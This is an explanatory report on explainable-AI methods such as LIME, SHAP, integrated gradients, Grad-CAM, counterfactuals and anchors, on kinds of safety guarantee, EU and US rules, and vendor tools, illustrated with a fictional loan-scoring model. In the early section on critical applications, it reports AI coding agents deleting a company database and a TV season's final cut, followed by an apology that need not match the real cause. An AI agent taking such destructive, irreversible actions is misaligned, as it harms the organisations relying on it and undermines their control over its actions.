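# Explainable AI and safety protocols for critical AI applications in organisations, and what they guarantee

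## What is a critical AI application, and what would count as a guarantee?

Explainable AI, or XAI, is research into methods for showing people why an AI system produced a given output. Banks, hospitals and other organisations use these methods alongside safety protocols, which are the tests, approval steps, monitoring and emergency stops meant to keep a system from doing harm. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, lists "safe" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system, and a system can have either one without the other.

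In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) trace the need for explanations to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with its own explanation component, and credit the later term XAI to a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the 2010s organisations took up neural networks and large collections of decision trees, which predicted well but which people could not read, so researchers wrote separate programs to explain them, including LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), based on interviews with organisations, found that the most common users of explanations were people debugging models, and that some firms treated explainability as a box to tick. Language models, by contrast, write fluent explanations of their own answers. Companies now also run them as agents that act directly on files and databases, so an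 explanation may have to account for an action such as deleting data. The Federal Reserve, a US bank regulator, still excludes generative and agentic AI from its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) as "novel and rapidly evolving".

### Three applications and the people in them

A critical application is a use of AI in which an error can seriously harm someone's health, safety, livelihood or rights, or an essential service. Whether an application is critical depends on how the AI is used, so a language model that drafts invitations becomes part of a critical application when a hospital uses it to summarise patient notes for a surgeon.

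The European Union's AI Act also classifies systems by their intended use. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu as *Annex III*, includes credit scoring, life and health insurance pricing, emergency patient triage, and safety components in road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list only partly overlaps with the definition above. The credit entry exempts fraud detection, though a false fraud alarm can block someone's access to their wages. Diagnosis in general is not listed, because the Act covers products such as medical devices separately. Agents are not listed as a category either, so an agent falls under the annex only when its task does, such as screening job applicants.

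In credit scoring, a model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and the bank uses that estimate to decide whether to lend. In diagnostic support, a model marks suspicious areas on a scan and a radiologist makes the diagnosis. A missed tumour can be fatal, and a false alarm can lead to needless surgery.

An AI agent that can change company records differs from both, because its output is the change itself, which can take effect before anyone reviews it. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds and then produced an apology. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's upcoming season in October. Losing a television season is hardly critical,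 but an agent with the same access to a pharmacy's prescription records would be a critical application.

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives legal definitions for two of the roles in these examples. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. A bank that builds a scoring model for its own use is therefore both. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* keeps both definitions unchanged.

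| Role | Loan scoring | Diagnostic support | Agent with access to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Software firm that builds the model | Maker of the scan-reading software | Firm that sells the agent |
| Deployer | Bank | Hospital | Company that owns the records |
| Staff user | Loan officer | Radiologist | Engineer who sets the task |
| Validator | Bank's model-risk team | Hospital's clinical safety team | Security or internal audit team |
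| Regulator | Banking supervisor | Medical device authority | Data protection authority, if the records are personal |
| Affected person | Applicant | Patient | Customer or employee in the records |

The validator, the least familiar figure, checks that a model is sound and performs well enough for its intended use. The Federal Reserve wants validators to provide "effective challenge", for which they need the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing in the organisation to get something changed.

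### The loan-scoring model

A fictional bank buys its scoring model from a software firm. The model estimates the probability that an applicant will default within two years. It uses five inputs: monthly income, the share of that income that already goes on debts, years in the current job, late payments in the past two years, and the size of the loan. The model contains 400 small decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number. It adds up these numbers and converts the total into a probability. Nobody can keep all 400 trees in mind at once, although anyone can follow a single tree.

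The bank refuses everyone above 10%. One applicant earns €2,600 a month, spends 38% of it on existing debts, has held her job for a year, has made two late payments and wants €15,000. The model puts her at 14%. A loan officer, who can overrule the model, turns her down.

Everyone in the first column of the table might ask for an explanation of that 14%, but they would want different things from it. The firm's engineers want to know whether the model has picked up some quirk of old loan data. The bank's managers are more interested in whether the system is worth what it costs. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) gives support for staff decisions and lower costs as examples of what a deployer might expect to learn about, and discrimination as the likely concern of affected people. The loan officer has a few minutes to decide whether to overrule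 this one score. A validator cares much more about the next 50,000 applicants than about this one, and the banking supervisor wants something it can check against a rule. The applicant wants to know whether the bank made a mistake and, if it did not, what would get her the loan.

Early work blurred some of these differences. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), which uses an insurance company as its example, puts the staff who operate a system and the customers it assesses into one community of "users". *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) separates them. It argues that doctors and bankers know the domain and need help with a decision, while patients and customers often know neither the domain nor the technology and may want to contest the result.

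Their interests can also conflict. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, spent ten more years in her job and asked for less. This is true, but the bank leaves out that the model would also have approved her if she were a man.

### Explanations and their neighbours

Transparency concerns the information available about a system. The bank is transparent if it tells applicants that a model scores them, which five inputs it uses and which past loans the firm trained it on. According to *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), the AI Act uses the term more broadly, to include technical documentation and whatever helps a deployer interpret an output. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair.

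An explanation is an account of why the system produced an output, such as "her two late payments raised the estimate more than anything else", or of how it behaves in general. It describes the model. Martens and colleagues point out that "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy" are different questions, since a model can predict well from proxies that don't cause the outcome. Years in a job, for example, may only correlate with whatever makes people repay.

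Suppose the applicant accepts the part about late payments and asks what entitles the bank to refuse people at 14%. She now wants a justification, and nothing in the 400 trees is relevant to it. It depends on the 10% cut-off, who had the authority to set it, and lending law. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes an explanation, which picks out the main factors behind a decision, from a justification, which gives the reasons why the decision is right and just.

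Evidence that a system is safe covers many cases. An international standard that NIST quotes defines a safe system as one that does not, "under defined conditions", endanger life, health, property or the environment. For the bank, the evidence would include how many past borrowers with scores near 10% defaulted, and whether the model errs more often for some groups than for others. Even a perfect explanation of one refusal provides none of this evidence. It may not even show that the refusal was sound. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that the source of an error can lie outside the model's internal logic. For example, if one of the two late payments belongs to another customer with the same name, the explanation "late payments raised the estimate" is correct even though the decision is wrong.

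That sentence about late payments is also a local explanation, one that concerns a single output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all applicants, for instance that late payments generally count for more than income. For a model like the bank's, both are usually post-hoc explanations, produced by applying a separate method to the finished model. One such method is SHAP, which gives each input a share of the score. The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, whose full calculation is simple enough for a person to read and check, such as a points table that fits on a page.

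However, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still needs to be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which language-processing models give some words more weight than others. Researchers had read the weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflected the model's reasoning.

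Those experiments raised doubts about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches how the model actually behaves or reached its output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Martens and colleagues describe a refusal letter that gives "employment stability" as the reason when the model never uses it. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg note that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not have needed the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. They imagine a program that classifies texts and highlights the words it supposedly relied on. The highlights fall on random meaningful words when the program is right and on random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust highlighted punctuation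 and would make fewer mistakes, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the program works. Jacovi and Goldberg also think strict faithfulness is unattainable because any explanation simplifies, so they would rather measure it by degrees.

Language models make this problem worse. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training favours explanations that sound right over accurate ones, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because different tests can lead to different conclusions. The contrite tone of Cursor's apology, for example, is no evidence that the apology identified what caused the deletion.

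### Four kinds of guarantee

Engineers use "assurance" to mean confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a stated property. In everyday use, "guarantee" is looser and can mean anything from a mathematical proof to a promise of a refund. At least four different things are called guarantees, and the bank could offer any of them to its applicants, its board or its supervisor.

The strictest guarantee is a proof under stated assumptions. For example, the software firm may want to show that a higher income can never count against an applicant. It can build each tree so that, with the other four inputs fixed, the tree's number stays level or falls as income rises. The sum of all 400 numbers must then also stay level or fall, and so must the estimated risk, if the conversion into a probability preserves order. This holds for every applicant without any testing. But the proof assumes that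 the running software matches the design and that the income figure is true, and it does not show whether 14% was a good estimate.

A statistical bound holds only for a stated population. Suppose the validators draw 1,000 of the bank's applications at random, compare the inputs with the applicants' documents and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The validators can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.3% of applications contain a mistake. With 50,000 applications a year, up to 150 people could still have wrong figures in their files. The bound also depends on the sample being random and on the validators spotting every mistake in it. If the bank starts taking applications through a comparison website, it faces distribution shift, a difference between the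 cases it tested and the cases it now receives, and the 0.3% bound no longer applies. Bounding the model's own errors is harder, because defaults take up to two years to show and the bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Much of what organisations keep on file, such as sign-offs, logs and validation reports, is evidence that a process was followed. This evidence holds only if the records are true, which checking the records alone cannot establish. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, took three made-up decision records and damaged them in 164 ways, one defect at a time, to see what an automatic format check would catch. The check rejected every version with a required field missing and accepted all the others. It also passed a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all blank. Brandes chose the defects, so the result does not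 predict how often real records fail, but any false record in the right format would pass such a check. Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues adjusting the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. Even an honest process can produce a bad model, and the Federal Reserve concedes that material model risk can remain after rigorous validation.

A legal duty with a remedy works differently, since it does not make the score more accurate. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, requires lenders to give a statement of reasons when they refuse a loan, as *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) notes. If the lender gives none, the applicant can enforce the duty, provided that a court or regulator will act. Organisations can also comply while explaining very little. The EU's Digital Services Act obliges online platforms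 to give reasons when they restrict someone's content, and Brandes examined 25 real statements from 25 platforms. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. That is a poor result for a duty to give reasons, although the sample is small and a language model did the coding, which Brandes checked.

The duty also has to be in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, amended the AI Act. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Act's rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, now apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a provider can promise to follow those rules, but a credit applicant cannot hold the provider to them. The Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk is even weaker because it sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for ignoring it, although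 they can act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of law or to unsafe practices.

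## How do the explanation tools offered to organisations work?

Most explanation tools on the market apply a published method to a trained model, so what they can show depends far more on the method than on the product. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients are feature attribution methods, which score each input by its contribution to an output. Grad-CAM highlights the regions of an image that raised the model's score for a particular class. A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would alter the result, and an anchor gives a rule that is enough to keep the result the same.

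| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Any model, one case, a definition of "nearby" | A short list of inputs with weights | Near this case, which inputs push the output up or down? |
| SHAP | Any model, one case, a comparison group | One number per input | Why does this output differ from the group's average? |
| Integrated gradients | A neural network, one case, a baseline | One number per input | How does the output build up between the baseline and this case? |
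| Grad-CAM | An image network, one image, a label | A coarse heatmap | Which regions raise the score for this label? |
| Counterfactual | A model, one case, a wanted result, a measure of distance | An altered version of the case | What small change would give the wanted result? |
| Anchor | Any model, one case, a required precision | An if-then rule | Which facts about this case are enough to fix the result? |

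The fictional bank's 400 trees are too many to work through by hand, so a model with two inputs will have to do. Let a be 1 if an applicant has a low income, and b be 1 if she has missed a payment. Otherwise each is 0. Her predicted risk of default is:

risk = 0.10 + 0.10a + 0.20b + 0.20ab

An applicant with neither low income nor a missed payment has a risk of 0.10. Low income alone raises it to 0.20 and a missed payment alone raises it to 0.30, but an applicant with both is at 0.60. The starting risk and the two separate increases add up to only 0.40. The other 0.20 appears only when both problems are present, which makes the risk hard to explain because it isn't obvious how much of that 0.20 comes from income. Every attribution method needs some rule for dividing it.

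### LIME

A model that is complicated overall may still behave almost like a straight line close to a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a program built on this idea. LIME only has to send inputs to the model and read the outputs, so the bank could run it without seeing the software firm's code.

LIME starts by making thousands of altered versions of the case. For a text it deletes random words, and for an image it greys out random patches. It then runs the model on every altered version and gives each one a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Finally it fits a simple linear formula g to the outputs of the model f, by making this sum as small as possible:

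Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where w(z) = exp(−D² ÷ σ²)

Here z is an altered version of the input, D is its distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weights decrease with distance. The user also limits how many inputs g may use, to keep the result readable. The coefficients of g are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a patient whom a model has labelled as having flu. The explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as counting towards the label and "no fatigue" as counting against it.

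The two-input model has only four possible versions of an applicant. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula gives low income a weight of 0.20 and the missed payment 0.30. With a smaller σ, a version with one change might count a quarter as much as the original, and a version with two changes a sixteenth as much. The weights then become 0.26 and 0.36. Both results are valid, but they rest on different definitions of "nearby", and a loan officer who sees only the weights cannot tell which definition the software used.

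LIME is good at finding the kind of quirk that the software firm's engineers worry about. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it on a classifier that sorted online posts into atheism and Christianity and got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal this, but anyone who read these words could see that the classifier would fail elsewhere.

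Ribeiro and colleagues also state two weaknesses of LIME. First, if the model's output curves sharply even close to the case being explained, no straight line will fit it well, although LIME can measure how well the line fits the samples. Second, an explanation can only include features that LIME alters. For example, greying out patches of a photograph cannot reveal that a model labels sepia pictures "retro" because of their overall colour.

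Sampling adds another uncertainty because two runs can draw different altered versions of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Drawing more samples reduces this uncertainty but takes longer. With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a model of 1,000 trees, but around ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image network.

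### SHAP and its comparison group

SHAP takes the difference between a model's output for one applicant and the average output for a comparison group, and divides it among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the division rule from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among players according to their contributions. SHAP treats the inputs as the players. The program starts from the group's average, switches in the applicant's values one input at a time, and records how much each switch changes the output. An input's effect can depend on when it is switched in, so SHAP averages that effect over every possible order.

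In symbols, the attribution of input j is:

φ(j) = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every set J of inputs that leaves out j. There are d inputs, and |J| of them are in J. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in J come before j, and the second is the effect of adding j at that point. The quantity v(J) is the average output when the inputs in J have the applicant's values and the rest take their values from the comparison group. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, describe this version of v as widely used.

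The applicant with both problems has a risk of 0.60. In a mixed comparison group, half the people have a low income and half have missed a payment, independently. A quarter therefore have both, and the average risk is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.30. In a low-income comparison group, everyone has a low income and half have missed a payment, so the average risk is 0.40.

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Average risk, mixed group | Average risk, low-income group |
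|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Low income | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Missed payment | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With the mixed group, low income adds 0.10 if it comes first (from 0.30 to 0.40) and 0.15 if it comes second (from 0.45 to 0.60). Its attribution is the average of the two, 0.125. The missed payment adds 0.15 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.175. The two attributions add up to 0.30, the difference between 0.60 and the group's average.

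With the low-income group, low income adds nothing in either order because everyone in the group already has it, so its attribution is 0. The missed payment adds 0.20 in both orders and accounts for the whole gap.

The model and the applicant are the same in both calculations. If the bank used the second, it could write to her that income played no part in her score. That is true as an explanation of why she scored worse than other people on low incomes, but badly misleading if she wants to know why better-off people get loans and she does not. A SHAP value therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the comparison group.

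AWS, Amazon's cloud business, acknowledges in its documentation page *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* that different baselines can produce different explanations of the same prediction, and it calls the choice of baseline "crucial". In IBM's software, the user picks the comparison group, called "background data", from a menu and then regenerates the explanation. Someone who dislikes one explanation can therefore get another without changing the model.

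Lundberg and Lee did prove something about SHAP, and the proof is a large part of its appeal. They list three properties:

- The attributions and the group's average must add up to the model's output.
- A missing input must get zero.
- If the model changes so that an input contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution must not fall.

Only Shapley values have all three. This is proved under stated assumptions, which is the strictest kind of guarantee, but the proof only covers how the gap is divided once someone has fixed v. It doesn't determine which comparison group to use or how much a person can infer from the result about other applicants. Günther and colleagues prove that for decision trees of unlimited complexity, a person can infer nothing about other applicants.

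Inputs that tend to occur together cause a further difficulty. Suppose half of a third comparison group has both problems and half has neither, giving an average risk of 0.35. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by averaging over people who share the inputs already switched in. Everyone in this group with a low income has also missed a payment, so switching in either input raises the average to 0.60, and each input gets 0.125. The widely used version draws the remaining inputs from the whole group instead, a shortcut that Lundberg and Lee justify by assuming that inputs are independent. This version gives income 0.10 and the missed payment 0.15. It gets these values by running the model on people with a low income and no missed payment, although the group contains no such people.

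The exact calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. The bank's five inputs form 32 possible sets, but 30 would form more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of sets. It fits a line as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. For decision trees, Tree SHAP is a faster way to calculate the exact values. Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* lists it for models like the bank's.

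SHAP can also produce a global explanation. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* describes one option, which is to average the size of each input's attribution over many individual explanations, ignoring the plus and minus signs. If the signs were kept, an input that adds 0.10 for one applicant and subtracts 0.10 for the next would appear to have no effect. The resulting ranking shows how much income matters across applicants, but not whether it raises or lowers the model's output.

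### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow a different calculation, because software can compute their gradients. A gradient, or slope, is how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. The slope at the case being explained can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so a method based on that slope would give the only input no credit.

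Their remedy is to start from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, and add up the slopes all the way from there to the actual case:

attribution(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) ÷ ∂xᵢ dα

F is the network, x is the case and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the case. In practice the software evaluates the slopes at 20 to 300 points along the line. The attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the case and the baseline, so users can quickly check that they have taken enough points.

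In the two-input model, the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, and both inputs rise from 0 to 1 together. The slope for income is 0.10 + 0.20b, which rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and averages 0.20. The slope for the missed payment rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and averages 0.30. The two averages add up to 0.50, the difference between the model's output with both problems (0.60) and at the baseline (0.10).

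SHAP gives the same two numbers for that baseline, but the methods do not always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, consider a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. The baseline is zero for both inputs, and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the actual values. The Shapley calculation gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

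The baseline raises the same problem as SHAP's comparison group. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one for which the network's output is close to zero, while *IG2* (2024) notes that there is still no consensus on which baseline is best. The choice matters in a hospital because dark areas of a scan can be medically important. The formula multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value, so with a black baseline every completely black pixel gets a score of zero, however much the network depends on it.

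Integrated gradients is of no use for the bank's 400 trees. Their output moves in jumps, with a slope of zero everywhere in between.

### Heatmaps

A radiologist is more likely to see a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the scan. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a common type of heatmap for convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid that records how strongly its pattern appears at each position.

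Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of the last such layer, where the patterns are closest to whole objects but the grid still preserves their position. The user picks a label, such as "tumour". The program computes the slope of that label's score with respect to every cell of every feature map, then averages the slopes within each map to get one weight per map. It adds the maps together using those weights, and sets any negative totals to zero:

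heatmap = max(0, Σ weight(k) × map(k))

The software then stretches the result over the original image. This method takes much less computation than covering one patch of the image at a time and rerunning the network, and in Selvaraju and colleagues' examples, the two approaches highlight very similar regions. The map is also specific to a label, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" map covers the cat rather than the dog.

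The map is also coarse. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 by 14 cells. If a hospital's software stretches that grid over a scan 1,400 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 100 by 100 pixels, which could contain a small nodule and everything around it. A warm patch in the right place therefore doesn't show whether the network responded to the nodule or to a surgical clip beside it. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Their map locates a cat but doesn't make clear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, so they combine it with a more detailed method that brings out features such as stripes.

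Setting negative totals to zero also matters for diagnosis, because it removes every region that lowered the score for "tumour". The radiologist therefore sees only the evidence in favour of that label.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining a model's decision without describing its internal workings. In their example, an applicant is told that the lender refused her a loan because she earned £30,000 and would have approved it if she had earned £45,000.

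To find such a statement, the software searches for an altered case x′ that gives the wanted output y′ while staying close to the real case x. It minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is the penalty for missing the target output, and d is the distance between the two cases. The software raises λ step by step until the output is close enough to the target.

Suppose a lender with the two-input model refuses everyone whose risk is above 0.25. Without the missed payment, the applicant's risk would fall from 0.60 to 0.20, whereas a higher income alone would only lower it to 0.30. The counterfactual explanation is therefore that she would have got the loan if she hadn't missed the payment. If the lender used the fictional bank's cut-off of 0.10, both inputs would have to change for her to get the loan. Her SHAP values would be the same under either cut-off, because here they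 explain her risk score rather than the decision that the counterfactual explains.

Most of the difficulty is in defining d. A change of one year in a job is not the same size as a change of one euro in income, so the software has to put them on a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each absolute change by that input's typical deviation in the data (the median distance from the median) and adding up the results. If the typical deviation of monthly income is €600, a rise of €300 counts as 0.5. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

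The choice of distance measure can strongly affect a counterfactual explanation. In one experiment, a small neural network predicted first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. For each of five students, a search looked for the smallest change that would produce an average prediction. When the distance measure ignored the variables' different scales, the search proposed an earlier grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. When the measure accounted for the scales, the search changed the exam score and left the earlier grades as they were, which at least gave explanations people could understand. For both black students in the sample, the counterfactual also included being white. This is useless as advice to the students, but it shows a validator that the network's output depends on race.

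The suggested scale would fail at the fictional bank if more than half of its past borrowers had no late payments, because the typical deviation of that input would be zero and the formula divides by it. Somebody would have to choose a substitute value, and applicants would never learn of that choice. A lower value makes a change in late payments count as larger, so more applicants would get explanations about their income instead.

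The search also treats each input as if it could change alone. But an applicant who takes a better-paid job goes back to zero years in her current job, which may cancel out the benefit of the higher pay. Wachter and colleagues accept this, but argue that accurate causal models are very hard to build and to explain to the public, and that treating inputs separately makes sense when the applicant is checking her file for mistakes. They also recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since the closest one may not be the most useful.

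Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual is easy to check, because the bank can enter the altered application and see whether the model approves it. It is much harder to establish that no smaller change would work. Günther and colleagues point out that practical search programs take shortcuts and are not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

### Anchors

An anchor gives conditions that keep the result the same, unlike a counterfactual, which gives a change that reverses it. *Anchors*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, follows their work on LIME and replaces LIME's list of weights with a rule such as "if the applicant has missed a payment, the model refuses".

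A rule's precision is the share of cases satisfying it that get the same result as the case being explained. Its coverage is the share of all cases that satisfy it. With the two-input model, the mixed group and a cut-off of 0.25, the rule "low income" has a precision of 50%, because the model rejects low-income applicants who have also missed a payment and accepts the rest. "Missed a payment" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. Adding low income to that rule would keep the precision at 100% but halve the coverage, so "missed a payment" is the better anchor.

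With more inputs, the software can't try every rule on every case, so it estimates precision by sampling altered versions of the case that still satisfy the rule. A forerunner described in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) builds the rule one condition at a time and uses a statistical bound to decide when one condition clearly beats the others. The user sets a target precision τ and a tolerated chance of error δ. *MAnchors* (2025) defines an acceptable rule as one that reaches τ with a probability of at least 1 − δ, and the best rule as the acceptable one with the widest coverage. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) reports that for text the standard software simplifies this by looking for the shortest rule, because calculating coverage takes a lot of computation and shorter rules usually cover more.

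Anchors therefore come with a statistical bound, unlike LIME's weights. But the bound applies to the altered cases the software generates, which may look quite different from next year's applicants. The bound also allows exceptions. Suppose the bank's software finds a rule with 95% precision that covers 10% of 50,000 applicants. Even if the generated cases match the real ones perfectly, about 250 of the 5,000 people who satisfy the rule will get a different result from the one it predicts.

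The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, lists practical limits of anchors. Continuous inputs must be divided into bands, so a rule about incomes between €2,500 and €3,000 could hide a jump in the model's output at €2,700. The search for a rule needs a lot of computing and may find no suitable one if the required precision is too high or the model too complex.

### What organisations can buy or download in late 2026

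Most of these methods are available as free code. The SHAP and LIME libraries are named after the methods they implement. Captum, a library for neural networks written in the PyTorch framework, includes integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. InterpretML includes several explanation methods and can also train explainable boosting machines, which people can read directly. DiCE generates counterfactuals.

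Amazon and Google both used to promote paid services built on the same methods, but are now winding them down. Amazon closed SageMaker Clarify, which computes SHAP values and measures of bias, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS will not add new features, according to its *Clarify availability change*. AWS directs new customers to the open SHAP library, which it calls "the same engine" that Clarify uses, and supplies sample code for running it on a schedule. It offers Bedrock Evaluations for language models, but warns that this does not replace explanations of conventional predictive models.

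Google Cloud stopped adding features to Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026 and will switch it off on 16 March 2027. Google, too, suggests SHAP and LIME as alternatives. The shutdown notice does not mention the explanation functions in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

The calculations hardly change for a buyer, since the services were largely wrappers around these methods. But a bank that used to fill in a vendor's settings page now has to run the library itself, choose the comparison group and the number of samples, and record both choices. If it updates the library or the group without recording the change, it may no longer be able to reproduce last year's explanations.

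Microsoft's Responsible AI dashboard takes its attributions from InterpretML and its counterfactuals from DiCE, and adds tools for fairness, error analysis and causal effects. Microsoft still presented it as a current tool in March 2026. According to Microsoft, the dashboard handles only models trained on tables of data, so it cannot explain a hospital's scan-reading network, for which Microsoft refers users to a separate open toolbox. Models must also be packaged in the format of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, or in a compatible wrapper. The dashboard displays at most 5,000 cases, so the fictional bank could load only a tenth of a year's applications.

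The dashboard also does not replace the explanations tab that Microsoft removed in March 2025 from AutoML, its feature for building models automatically. When Smith (2025), in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, asked on a support forum where the charts had gone, a Microsoft moderator recommended the dashboard. However, Microsoft's documentation lists AutoML models among those the dashboard does not support.

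IBM sells explanations as part of watsonx.governance, a suite for keeping track of an organisation's AI models. According to IBM's *watsonx.governance*, the suite also covers models hosted by Amazon or Microsoft. LIME and SHAP can explain these models because they need only a model's inputs and outputs. IBM's *Configuring explainability* describes how the customer chooses SHAP or LIME and sets the number of altered versions of the input used for each explanation. The customer can also mark some inputs as controllable, such as the size of a loan, so that the software looks for changes a person could make.

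The suite also calculates a stability score between 0 and 1 by comparing the latest ranking of the most important inputs with an earlier one. A falling score is a useful sign that the model or the applicants have changed, but a high score is weak evidence that the explanations are correct, because an explanation that was equally wrong in January and June would score close to 1. IBM's product description nevertheless advertises outcomes "free from harmful bias and drift", although no setting on that page could establish this.

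IBM's stated limits concern whether the software will run. For example, large samples may fail to process, and an equals sign in a column name may cause an error. Microsoft similarly lists file formats and maximum numbers of columns. AWS's warning about baselines is unusual because it concerns what an explanation means. A bank that reads these lists will learn whether the tool accepts its model, but very little about whether the loan officer should rely on the result.

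It is hard to say how widely organisations use these tools, because the vendors' documentation covers features and not customer numbers. AWS's *Model Explainability* lists modellers, developers and "other internal stakeholders" as the audience for Clarify, much like the model debuggers in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*. AWS's *SageMaker Clarify explainability with SageMaker AI Autopilot* lists more ambitious uses, including meeting regulatory requirements and supporting human decisions. It offers SHAP values for all of them, although a refused applicant who has only a letter cannot rerun the calculation with another comparison group, as a developer looking for a bug can.

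## When can an organisation use a model that people can read directly?

Organisations need comparison groups, baselines and distance measures only when they cannot read the model itself. With an inherently interpretable model, a loan officer or validator can follow the whole calculation, so no second program has to approximate it. An interpretable model may predict less accurately, and how much less depends mostly on the kind of data.

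### Scorecards, rules and curves

A scorecard gives whole-number points for facts about a case and converts the total into a risk. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a five-line scorecard that estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or older subtracts one, and the other lines concern earlier arrests. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, and a total of 3 means 88.1%. People have written scorecards by hand since at least the 1920s, but a program chose the lines and points of this one from data.

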